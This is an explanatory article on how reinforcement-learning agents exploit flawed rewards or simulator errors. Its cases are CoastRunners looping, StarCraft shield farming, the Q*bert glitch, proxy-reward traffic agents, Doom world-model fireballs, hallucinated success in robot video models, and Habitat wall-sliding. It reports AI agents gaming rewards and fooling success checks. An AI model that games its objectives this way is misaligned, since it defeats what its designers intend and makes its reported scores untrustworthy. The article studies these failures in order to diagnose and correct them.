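Cross-evaluation shows no error in the dynamics, because OpenAI wanted the agent to race in CoastRunners itself, where targets return. In both training and the target setting, circling earns 360 points and finishes no races, so the whole gap is due to the reward, whichever correction the analyst makes first. The returning targets are still one cause of the behaviour, since removing them reverses the ranking by game score. But a version without them would be an inaccurate copy of CoastRunners in which the flaw in the score would happen not to show.

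Changing the environment might still help. An agent trained on targets that don't reappear could well race properly in the real game, because it would never have learned the loop. But if it continued training there on the same score, it could discover the loop and switch to it. Dharna and colleagues are right that a designer could not find the problem by reading the scoring rule alone, because points for targets are a reasonable measure of racing on some tracks but can mislead an agent on others.

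OpenAI's suggestions all concern what the agent learns to pursue. The agent could imitate human racers, learn from people's ratings of its play, or infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games. OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough, but its post does not report testing this on CoastRunners. OpenAI also warned that a reward inferred from other games could be wrong.

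### StarCraft agents that kept their enemies alive

An experiment in the strategy game StarCraft II recorded both the coded reward and the intended result while agents trained. It used *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The goal is to win as many battles as possible. By default, agents receive reward for damaging and killing enemies, plus a bonus for winning, so they can start learning before they can win.

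Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that absorb damage and slowly recharge. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again, even when they could have killed the units, because damage to a shield earned reward every time.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes what appears to be the same exploit in a battle where the agents control three Stalkers against five Zealots. Stalkers can shoot from a distance but lose at close quarters, so a good tactic is to shoot, retreat and shoot again. After a little training, the agents won almost every battle. Later their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable.

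This pattern is good evidence of a wrong reward, because an engine bug that helped the agents win would have raised both the return and the win rate. The evidence is a plot of one example training run, and the shield tactic is the paper's somewhat tentative inference. Still, the run shows that agents can learn the intended behaviour and then abandon it, so a team that checked only the early results would have missed the problem.

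Shields recharge under the ordinary rules of StarCraft II, just as targets return under the ordinary rules of CoastRunners. Dharna and colleagues report that the developers patched the exploit. The 2021 result suggests that the patch did not cover every battle or that the later experiment used an unpatched version.

The benchmark also offers a simpler reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This removes the incentive to keep enemies alive, but some early agents trained without the extra rewards won by leaving the area where they controlled their units. Such a reward can also be too sparse to teach an agent much. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports relatively poor results from a win-or-loss reward against a strong computer opponent. The game's built-in score did not always rise with the win rate, particularly against weak opponents, and agents that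 pursued it could miss their best chance to attack the enemy base.

### Q*bert and the choice of target

In CoastRunners and StarCraft, the agents exploited rules that the games' makers had deliberately included. Q*bert is harder to classify because the agent exploited a bug in the game. The player in Q*bert hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each cube by landing on it. Once every cube has changed, the next round begins. Enemies, including a snake called Coily, chase the player.

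Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play the version for the Atari 2600 home console. Their method, an evolution strategy, repeatedly tested 798 slightly altered copies of a network and combined the 50 that scored highest. One network completed the first round and then jumped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second round. The cubes began to blink, and the agent gained close to a million points before its time ran out.

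The trick was unreliable, and the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test runs that differed only in their starting conditions. The highest average that Chrabaszcz and colleagues report for Q*bert is 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. These figures are consistent with about eight very high scores and 22 low ones, so the average is not typical of either group.

The agents played through an emulator, which is software that imitates the console, and some players suspected that the emulator caused the glitch. Evidence from real consoles makes this unlikely. In a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), one player reported triggering the glitch on his own console, and another remembered seeing it often. The Atari Compendium, a reference site for Atari games, also describes the glitch on a real cartridge. In a thread started by LS650 (2018), another user later offered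 an unconfirmed theory that the program might keep writing an enemy's horizontal position over the timer that should end the round.

According to the Atari Compendium, a player who repeats the agent's exact moves on a real console, or in the Stella emulator, soon ends the glitched round. To prevent this, the player has to pause slightly before the first jump after completing the pyramid. An engineer whose cross-evaluation replayed only the recorded moves could therefore wrongly conclude that the glitch existed only in the researchers' emulator. The policy responds to what is on the screen, so replaying its moves does not test it. A proper test would run the network itself on the console many times, since it often failed in the researchers' emulator too.

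Even once the source of the bug is settled, the diagnosis depends on the target setting, because dynamics are wrong only if they differ from what they are meant to match. Q*bert has at least three possible target settings.

| Target setting | Does the glitch exist there? | If designers want the highest score | If designers want pyramids completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 2600 program | Yes | No fault | Reward misspecification |
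| Arcade original | Probably not | Dynamics exploitation | One exploit that needs both faults |
| Rules as players understand them | No | Dynamics exploitation | One exploit that needs both faults |

If the target is the Atari program, the glitch is part of the target dynamics, and a researcher who wants the highest possible score has no reason to object to the agent using it. Krakovna and colleagues similarly say that exploiting a loophole in an Atari benchmark does not matter if the purpose is to test how well an algorithm achieves a given objective. But if the researcher wants the agent to complete pyramids, the score is misspecified, as in CoastRunners.

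The Atari program may be an inaccurate copy of the arcade game. BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* reports that Warren Davis, who worked on the original, said he did not know the Atari code but doubted that the arcade version would behave this way. If he is right, the agent exploited a difference between the two versions. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* (2018) blurs the distinction between them by saying that the agent played "the arcade classic Q*bert".

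The target could also be the game as people understand it, in which completing a pyramid leads to the next one. No program has to contain these exact rules, but a human referee could apply them and would reject the glitch. If the designers also want completed pyramids rather than points, the exploit depends on both faults, as glitch circling does in the worked example.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues were comparing algorithms by their scores on Atari games, so the Atari program is the most natural target. If so, the simulator was not wrong, and the reward was wrong only if they also wanted the agent to play as people do.

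A second Q*bert agent jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was beside it, and the enemy followed. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent lost a life but earned enough points from the enemy's death to gain another, so it could repeat the jump indefinitely. This would be a scoring loop like the one in CoastRunners. The Atari Compendium lists the jump as a bug, similar to an older trick in which the player loses no life. Players could use the older trick to score more than 100,000 points without leaving the first pyramid. This casts doubt on BBC News's statement that no human player was believed to have found the agent's tricks.

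Emulated games can also contain real dynamics errors. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that in the Arcade Learning Environment's version of Montezuma's Revenge, a player on the last life could not progress to the next level, although the original game allows it. Agents had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, so they often reached the end of the level on their last life and got stuck. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, traced endless games of BattleZone to an emulator bug. Even 20 hours of random actions in a stuck game produced no reward and did not end it. Neither bug helped an agent score, so neither is a case of dynamics exploitation.

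### One simulator, two rewards

Famous game cases usually come to light because somebody notices odd behaviour, so they cannot show how often a wrong reward causes trouble. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, created the problem deliberately. They trained agents on a "proxy" reward, which corresponds to the coded reward, and scored the results on a "true" reward, which corresponds to the intended objective. Both scores come from the same simulator, so only the reward differs between them.

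Pan and colleagues used four environments and nine proxies. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some substituted a different measure, and one monitored only part of the road network. They then varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Proxies tested | Proxies where true reward fell | Proxies with a sudden shift |
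|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. Pan and colleagues wanted short average journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, so the motorway traffic flowed freely and the stopped cars never arrived.

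Average speed can rise even as the average time on the road gets longer. In an invented example, ten cars each have one kilometre to travel. If all ten merge and drive at 15 metres per second, the average speed is 15 and the average time is 67 seconds. If one car waits for ten minutes while the other nine drive at 20, the average speed rises to 18, but the average time rises to 105 seconds. The stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, but every extra second of waiting adds to the average time, which can grow without limit.

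Pan and colleagues call this kind of sudden change a "phase transition". At some network size, the agent switches to a different strategy and the true reward falls sharply. Tests on smaller networks would give little warning. But all four transitions occurred in the traffic and COVID-19 simulators, so the experiments do not show how common such shifts are elsewhere.

Other forms of capability mattered besides network size. Traffic agents with finer control over acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. More infection testing gave the COVID-19 agents better information, and their true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

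In these experiments, the "true" reward is the one that somebody has decided measures the intended objective. In the insulin task, the proxy measured the patient's health risk, while the true reward measured expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which raised the total cost. Many doctors would prefer this result, although it counts as a failure here. The experiment shows that optimising one objective can harm another.

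Pan and colleagues also found that most of their proxies correlated positively with the true reward, including several that led agents to misbehave. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability helps explain this, because two rewards can match on most policies and still differ on the one that an optimiser finds. A designer who checks only the correlation on ordinary behaviour could therefore approve a harmful proxy.

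Comparing rewards within one simulator did not rule out simulator bugs. In another Riverraid task, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continued. Pan and colleagues call this a simulator bug but do not say whether the original cartridge also has it, so the question about Q*bert's target setting applies here too.

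More recent cases support the general finding but not the particular thresholds. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same failures persist in modern AI models and that greater capability can make them worse. They also extend the pattern beyond reinforcement learning, citing an image-translation network that hid details of aerial photographs in the maps it produced. But their cases differ in model, task and objective at once, so they cannot isolate the effect of capability. Pan and colleagues isolated it by changing only the size of the network.

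## An agent trained inside a learned copy of Doom: wrong dynamics under an unchanged reward

In the Atari experiments, researchers could train an agent in the same program they wanted it to play. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) deliberately gave up this advantage. They trained neural networks to imitate a scene from the shooting game Doom, trained an agent entirely inside this imitation, called a learned world model, and then moved the agent to the real game. Nobody writes the rules of a learned world model, so nobody can read through them for bugs, but researchers can still test the model against the real game.

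In the scene, Take Cover, monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent can move left, move right or stand still. It earns one point for every time step it stays alive. A run lasts at most 2,100 time steps, or about a minute, and the task counts as solved if the agent survives for more than 750 time steps on average over 100 consecutive runs.

### How Ha and Schmidhuber built the copy

In "World Models" (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of random moves in VizDoom, a version of Doom for AI research. They used the recordings to train two networks, a compressor and a predictor.

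The compressor reduces each frame from 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels in three colours) to a code of 64 numbers. It learns to do this by trying to redraw the original frame from the code.

The predictor uses the current code, the player's move and its memory of the run so far to predict the next code. Because a monster may or may not fire, it outputs probabilities instead of a single answer. It combines several bell curves, so it can represent firing and standing still as separate possibilities rather than averaging them. It also predicts the probability that the player dies in the next frame.

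The controller, which chooses the moves, has 1,088 parameters, compared with about 1.7 million in the predictor. Each parameter is the weight for one of the 64 numbers in the code or the 1,024 in the predictor's memory. The controller adds up the weighted numbers and moves left, moves right or stays, depending on the total. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it with an evolution strategy that tested 64 candidates at a time over 16 runs each.

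All of these runs took place inside the predictor, without Doom itself running. At each step, the program drew the next code at random from the predicted probabilities, the controller chose a move, and the predictor used that move to produce the next set of probabilities. The run ended when the predicted probability of death rose above 50%.

### Fireballs that disappeared

In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing during some runs. If a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it vanish.

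This cannot happen in the real game. Doom's program stores a fireball as an object with its own position and speed, and a player who steps sideways can only dodge it. The learned model represents a fireball only as a pattern in the code and the memory, and every move enters the calculation that produces the next pattern. The recordings contained only random play, so a deliberate sequence of moves could take the predictor into situations it had never been trained on, where training had not corrected it for predicting that the fireball disappears. The model also failed to keep the number of monsters constant.

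The controller could read the predictor's memory, which made the problem worse. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player see the game engine's internal state, which makes it much easier to find moves that manipulate the engine directly.

They also tried the same design on a car-racing game, but trained the controller in the actual game and used the two networks only to describe the scene. The agent averaged 906 points, just above the 900 needed to solve the task. Because the real game computed the score, errors in the predictor could have made this agent drive badly but could not have earned it points.

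### Scores inside the model and in the real game

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five settings of a "temperature", τ (tau), which controls how randomly the program draws the next code. They then tested each controller, unchanged, in VizDoom. The ± figures show how much the scores varied between runs.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
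| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

This is close to a clean test of the dynamics. The designers wanted the agent to survive, and the program counted survival in both the learned copy and the real game, so the coded reward is the same as the intended objective. A full cross-evaluation therefore needs only the two scores in each row, instead of four. At a temperature of 0.50, the controller survives 1,864 fewer steps in the real game than in the learned copy, and the difference is entirely due to the dynamics.

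A better survival reward would not have helped either. Ha and Schmidhuber could have added a penalty for being hit, but fireballs that never formed could not have hit the agent. A bonus for each fireball dodged would have rewarded the agent for finding harmless imaginary fireballs. A penalty for making fireballs vanish would have required someone to notice the trick first, and it would have left the model's other errors in place. Dharna and colleagues accordingly list the case among weaknesses of the environment, not flawed rewards.

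The test does not perfectly separate simulator errors from reward errors, because the survival count depends on the model's predicted probability of death. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the paper, Ha and Schmidhuber explain that they used a 50% cutoff because it was more stable than drawing deaths at random. If the predicted risk stayed at 30% on every step, a run in the model would never end, although a player who really faced that risk would have less than a 3% chance of surviving ten steps. An agent could exploit this without making any fireballs disappear. The rule of one point per step would still be right, so the error would lie in how the model decides whether the agent is alive.

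### What the added randomness changed

The usual way to apply a temperature is to raise each outcome's probability to the power 1/τ and then rescale the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the predictor gives a monster a 10% chance of firing. At a temperature of 0.50 the chance falls to about 1.2%, and at 0.10 it falls to about 3 in 10 billion. At 1.15 it rises to 13%. A higher temperature also widens the bell curves, so the fireballs move less predictably.

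Ha and Schmidhuber report that at the 0.10 setting, the monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did. The controller therefore needed no trick to score 2,086 in the learned copy, and it had no reason to learn anything. Its score of 193 in the real game is what we would expect from an agent that has learned nothing. Ha and Schmidhuber describe that score as worse than random play, but the difference of 17 steps is small compared with the variation between runs.

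At higher temperatures monsters do fire, and the controller can't reliably stop them. The same moves only sometimes make a fireball vanish, so a controller that relies on them often dies, and one that dodges tends to live longer. As the temperature rose from 0.10 to 1.15, the score inside the model fell by 56%, while the real score rose more than fivefold. At 1.30 the model became so hard that the controller learned less, although its real results varied much less.

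The randomness made the model less like the real game, since fireballs wandered and players died without explanation. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the setting as a trade-off between realism and exploitability. Engineers who randomise hand-written simulators make a similar trade-off.

The effect of randomness also depends on where it is added. Ha and Schmidhuber added noise to the model's predictions rather than to the agent's actions. *WoVR+* (2026), which trains robot policies in a learned model, reports that making the agent's actions too random produces more false predictions, because jerky movements take the model away from its training data.

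Their remedy also depends on testing in the real game. Across the five temperatures, scores inside the model and scores in the real game have a correlation of −0.91, so a designer who could see only the scores inside the model would have chosen the controller trained at 0.10, which did worst in the real game. The correlation is partly due to higher temperatures making the model harder, but the designer could not have separated that effect from exploitation.

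### When a network also judges success

Counting how long an agent survives is simple, but training a robot to lift a box requires a way to recognise that the box has been lifted. Inside a learned model, another network usually does this, and it can be wrong even when the predicted motion is right.

In *PrimeSim* (2026), a classifier checks every generated video frame, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the classifier accepts any frame as showing success. Training on this rule is risky because one wrongly accepted frame is enough to earn the reward. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of frames and its errors were independent, a 200-frame video of a failed attempt would earn the reward 87% of the time. Errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but an agent could learn to produce frames that fool the classifier.

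*Dream to Remember* (2026) builds its success classifier on the world model's own image encoder, so an error in the encoder can affect both the predicted scene and the reward. The agent earns reward for every step classified as complete, and the run stops once the classifier's confidence exceeds 90%. Without that rule, the agent could keep collecting reward after finishing. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) goes further, training one video model to predict both the next frames and whether the robot has succeeded.

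With such a model, a drop in performance on transfer may also come from errors in the reward, not just the dynamics. A person can often tell these errors apart by watching the generated video. The predicted motion is wrong if the video shows a successful grasp that would fail in reality, and the reward is wrong if the video shows a missed grasp that the model still scores as a success.

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, describe both kinds of error in one project. They trained policies from scratch inside models learned from recordings of real robots. In one task, a Unitree G1 humanoid had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The dynamics were clearly wrong in two of the generated videos. In one, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed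 at a distance and pulled the box in by what Amigo and colleagues call an "invisible force".

In another task, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. The reward was 1 for frames that resembled the task and 10 for frames with the cube in the goal. When Amigo and colleagues trained it with PPO on short runs, the robot repeatedly approached the cube and backed away, collecting rewards of 1. As with circling a checkpoint, a more accurate model would not have removed the incentive. Reaching the goal still earned more reward, and doubling the length of the runs was enough to stop this behavior.

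### Whether gains in a video model reach real robots

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared video models trained on different data. One learned from human demonstrations, which mostly show a robot succeeding. Another learned from a robot that played with objects unsupervised and often missed, dropped or knocked them over. With six hours of data each, the two models predicted successful movements about equally well, but the second better predicted missed grasps and collisions. The most common error in the models trained on human data was "hallucinated success", in which the video showed the task going well when it had failed.

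Yin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning inside the models to improve a robot's policy. On two tasks, training in the play-based model raised real-world success by up to 65% over the original policy. Training in the demonstration-based model was unstable and lowered real-world success, because the policy learned to "hack" the model. They describe only one reward function, trained to estimate progress from images, which suggests that the difference came mainly from the dynamics. This evidence is not conclusive, because the reward function could also have mistaken a failure for progress.

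The play-based model also predicted ordinary policies' success rates well, with a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real rates across 18 policies. But none of these policies had been optimised inside the model, so the correlation is less reassuring than it seems, as with Pan and colleagues' proxy rewards.

*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trained policies in seven learned models under three reward designs and judged them all by the same success test in a conventional simulator. Every combination improved on the starting policy, but none matched training directly in that simulator. On one task with one reward design, policies trained in three of the models succeeded 63%, 67% and 71% of the time. The gains were modest on a real robot lifting a bottle, where policies trained in two of the models completed an average of 25% and 30% of the task's stages, compared with 10% for the starting policy.

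### Penalties for uncertainty

Raising the temperature adds randomness everywhere, including where the model is accurate. A more selective remedy penalises the agent only where the predictions are unreliable. To find those places, engineers train several networks on the same data, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual measure:

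disagreement = average of (each network's prediction − mean prediction)²

The program then subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from the reward:

penalised reward = reward − λ × disagreement.

Suppose three networks all predict that an ordinary gait will move a robot at 3 metres per second. For a strange gait they predict 3, 5 and 7, which gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 2.67. If the reward is the mean predicted speed, the strange gait scores 5 and the ordinary gait scores 3. Subtracting a penalty of λ times the variance leaves the ordinary gait at 3, because the networks agree on it. The strange gait drops to 3.67 with λ = 0.5, which is still the higher score, and to 2.33 with λ = 1, which is the lower one.

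*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) tested this penalty on a model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards inside the model by exploiting its errors. A λ of 1.0 gave a good balance between learning and caution. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced the set-up and found that as λ grew, the gap between predicted and tested returns shrank, but reward inside the model also fell. The best value depends on the scale of the rewards and of the disagreement, so 1.0 is not a general recommendation.

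The penalty changes the coded reward to compensate for a fault in the dynamics. It encodes where the model is likely to be wrong, not how the designers want the robot to walk. If exploitation falls after a team adds the penalty, that does not show that the original reward was misspecified.

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) is stricter and uses the model only where the estimated uncertainty is below a threshold. Either method fails if the predictions share the same error. Amigo and colleagues found that a small model's predictions varied by only about a quarter of its actual error, and they call the model "confidently wrong". Policies trained only on this model's predictions failed every real attempt at all three tasks.

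### Shorter runs and fresh real data

Errors also accumulate less if the agent trains on short stretches of prediction. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of predicting something impossible at each step. A five-step run will contain such an error about 5% of the time, and a 64-step run about 47% of the time. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon" within which a policy can gain only a limited amount from a model's errors.

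In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a system looks a short way ahead and plans again at every step. On one simple task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, its predicted and actual returns differed little. The paper tentatively attributes this to the short horizon and the replanning. But a short run may end before the robot has lifted anything, so the program needs a separate estimate of what would have happened next, and that estimate can also be wrong.

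Fresh real data corrects the model itself. Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policies on the real humanoid, where the box did not jump into its hand, and added the recordings to the training data. Seven rounds of this added 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5. In the retrained model the box no longer moved by itself, and the final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. That figure reflects the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the new data contributed. In every round they also retrained the network that judged success, so the repair could have corrected errors in the reward as well as in the dynamics.

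The recordings must come from the policy being trained. *WMPO* (2025) adapts its video model to the policy's own real runs and reports that the failures the model generates are otherwise unrealistic. As the policy changes during training, it reaches new situations where a model trained on earlier runs is likely to be wrong, so *World-VLA-Loop* trains the model further on runs from each updated policy.

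*WorldSample* (2026) combines real robot runs with generated ones throughout training. Over five tasks, its success rate on the real robot averaged 82%, against 69% for *WMPO*'s method and 56% for HIL-SERL, which learns from the real robot without a world model. On the hardest task, *WorldSample* succeeded 42% of the time and HIL-SERL 10%.

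## Robots tested in reality: repairing the simulator or repairing the reward

Engineers who train a physical robot in simulation can take measurements in the real setting by running the trained policy on the robot. In indoor navigation, researchers used such measurements to find a faulty collision rule in the simulator, and they fixed it. Designers of walking robots more often leave the simulator as it is and add terms to the reward. This can work even when the simulated physics is at fault, but it has drawbacks that repairing the simulator avoids.

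### Agents that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) trained nine agents in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, to reach a given point in a building they had never seen. Each agent receives the distance and direction to the goal, along with camera images. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal in at most 200 steps.

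In Habitat and several other simulators used for navigation research, an agent that hit a wall at an angle slid along it instead of stopping. Video-game characters usually do the same, which makes the game easier to control. The agents learned to take shortcuts by sliding around obstacles. The real robot, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot, has bump sensors that stop it on contact.

To compare simulation with reality, Kadian and colleagues arranged cardboard boxes in a laboratory in three layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. Every agent drove the same five routes three times in each layout, both on the robot and in the simulator. This gave 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours, and 405 simulated ones. A laser scanner located the robot to within about 7 cm, accurate enough to judge whether it stopped within 20 cm of the goal.

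They then calculated the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real performance across the nine agents, for both success rate and success weighted by path length (SPL). SPL is 0 for a failed run; for a successful run, it is the length of the shortest route divided by the distance the agent travelled, up to a maximum of 1.

| | Original settings, sliding on | Best settings, sliding off |
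|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Kadian and colleagues tested the same agents in both columns and changed only the simulator, so the improvement cannot come from retraining. With sliding on, all but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulator, while their real success rates varied widely. Scores bunched near the maximum make it hard to tell which agent is better, which helps to explain why 0.18 is so low.

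The figures for the best settings are probably a little optimistic. Kadian and colleagues searched 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, and picked the one with the highest correlation. They tested only nine agents in one room, so some of that gain could be luck. The best combination had no movement error, although real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error was wrong. The correlation also depended on the quality of the scans, falling by 23% when they deleted 5% of the triangles that made up the simulated room.

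### How much the score contributed

The score also had a small fault. Habitat measured each movement as a straight line from start to finish, even if the agent had slid around something on the way. Suppose an agent slides 15 cm along one side of a box and 20 cm along the next. It has travelled 35 cm, but Habitat would count only the 25 cm straight line through the box. Kadian and colleagues say that the agents optimised SPL, so this error made sliding more attractive.

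Correcting the distance measurement alone would not have been enough, since the success rate ignores path length and still had the lower of the two correlations with reality. Turning sliding off fixes both faults, because an agent that stops on contact travels only in straight lines, which Habitat measures correctly.

The repair clearly made simulated tests a better guide to reality, but it is harder to tell whether it also produced better robots. On the real robot, the three agents trained with sliding on averaged an SPL of 0.61, and the six trained with it off averaged 0.55. This is not a fair comparison, because only the six trained with movement error. Still, it gives little support to Kadian and colleagues' remark that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world.

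Sliding also raised the scores of agents trained without it, since any agent that bumps into things benefits from a rule that keeps it moving. In the simulated laboratory, turning sliding off lowered average SPL by 0.20 for the three agents trained with it and by 0.13 for the other six. Only the difference between the two drops, about 0.07, may reflect a learned exploit, and part of that may come from the difference in movement error instead.

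*Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) later adopted the same repair. It disabled sliding so that the agent could not cheat, and counted a run as a failure after 40 collisions. Kadian and colleagues could instead have left sliding on and penalized the agent for each collision. Designers of walking robots often choose this kind of remedy.

### A robot dog that moved by vibrating

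A walking robot is harder to simulate than a wheeled one, because its feet repeatedly strike the ground and its motors work against sudden loads. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot, the A1, to follow a user's commands for speed and rate of turning. Their basic reward depended only on how closely the robot matched those commands. With this reward alone, the simulated robot learned to vibrate its feet violently against the ground.

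The usual remedy is a list of penalties. Escontrela and colleagues tested an existing reward with 13 additional terms for things like high torque, sudden changes of action and large contact forces. They also tested replacing the list with a "style reward" learned from 4.5 seconds of motion-capture recordings of a German Shepherd.

To compute the style reward, a second neural network, the discriminator, looks at two successive states of the robot and estimates whether they came from the dog or from the policy. Training pushes its output *D* toward 1 for the dog and −1 for the policy. The style reward is

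max[0, 1 − 0.25(*D* − 1)²],

so a movement that the discriminator takes for the dog's earns 1, and one it confidently attributes to the policy earns 0. The total reward is 0.35 times the speed-matching reward plus 0.65 times the style reward.

The table gives the simulated results at the slowest and fastest commanded speeds. Cost of transport is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed, so a lower figure means a more efficient gait.

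| Reward | Speed when commanded 0.4 m/s | Cost of transport | Speed when commanded 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed matching only | 0.42 | 14.03 | 1.61 | 5.18 |
| With 13 hand-written terms | 0.41 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| With motion-capture style | 0.36 | 1.07 | 1.52 | 1.12 |

The vibrating policy matched the commanded speed very well, but it used far more power than the policy trained with the style reward. At the slowest speed, a 12 kg robot would need about 690 watts of mechanical power with the vibrating policy, compared with about 45 watts with the other.

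Escontrela and colleagues say both that the reward was under-specified and that the policy exploited inaccurate simulator dynamics. Their measurements support the first explanation more directly. The cost of transport comes from the simulator, so the gait was wasteful even by the simulator's own physics, and the basic reward took no account of energy. To confirm the second, they would have had to try the gait on a real robot, but they considered it too violent for that. The policy with the style reward did walk on the real A1.

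### Safety terms in DrEureka

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran the faulty policy on a robot. Their system, also called DrEureka, uses the language model GPT-4 to write the reward function. In one task, a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to run forward at 2 metres per second. They asked GPT-4 for one reward with safety instructions, such as keeping the torso level and at a height of 34 cm, and for another without them.

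With the safety instructions, the policy ran at 1.70 m/s in the simulator and 1.21 m/s on the real robot. Without them, it reached 1.83 m/s in the simulator by dragging three of the robot's feet and its hip along the ground. On the real track, the robot fell on its face at the starting line, for a speed of 0.

Speed means the same thing in the simulator and on the track, so each policy's drop in speed between the two comes from the difference in dynamics. The safety terms in the reward reduced this drop from 1.83 to 0.49 m/s, although nobody had corrected the simulator. Ma and colleagues wanted a steady, upright gait, but the robot was visibly dragging its hip in the simulator, so the reward was also at fault.

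The two reward formulas show why training favoured different gaits. Without the safety instructions, the main term was

exp[−(speed − 2)²/2],

with deductions for jerky actions and for rotation. The safer reward multiplied five factors, including

exp(−|speed − 2|) × exp(−5 × |torso height − 0.34|).

If the dragging robot held its torso 14 cm too low and we ignore the other terms, the first formula gives dragging at 1.83 m/s a higher score (0.99) than upright running at 1.70 m/s (0.96). The second formula gives dragging 0.42 and upright running 0.74. It multiplies the factors, so the robot cannot make up for bad posture with speed.

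### Why a reward term can suppress a fault in the physics

Most simulators are accurate for some movements and wrong for others. A reward term that penalises the inaccurate movements can lead the optimiser to a policy that the simulator models correctly, although the simulator's errors remain. The uncertainty penalties used with learned world models work the same way, except that a program estimates where the errors are, while the designer of a hand-written term has to know or guess.

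The glitch launch from the first worked example illustrates this. Suppose the robot can also leap, a genuine movement that covers more ground than walking. The designers add a penalty for the force of each footfall. The penalty is a weight multiplied by 1 for walking, 8 for leaping and 15 for the glitch launch. These numbers are again invented.

| Movement | Simulator, no penalty | Simulator, weight 0.5 | Simulator, weight 1 | Distance score in reality |
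|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 10 |
| Leaping | 14 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Glitch launch | 20 | 12.5 | 5 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is too small and the robot still learns the glitch launch. With a weight of 1, it learns to walk, so the designers get a working robot without changing the physics. The robot switches from launching to walking at a weight of about 0.71.

But no penalty weight makes the robot learn to leap, which is the best movement in reality. Any penalty large enough to rule out the glitch launch also makes leaping score lower than walking. Correcting the floor would reduce the glitch launch's score to 0 and leave leaping with the highest score.

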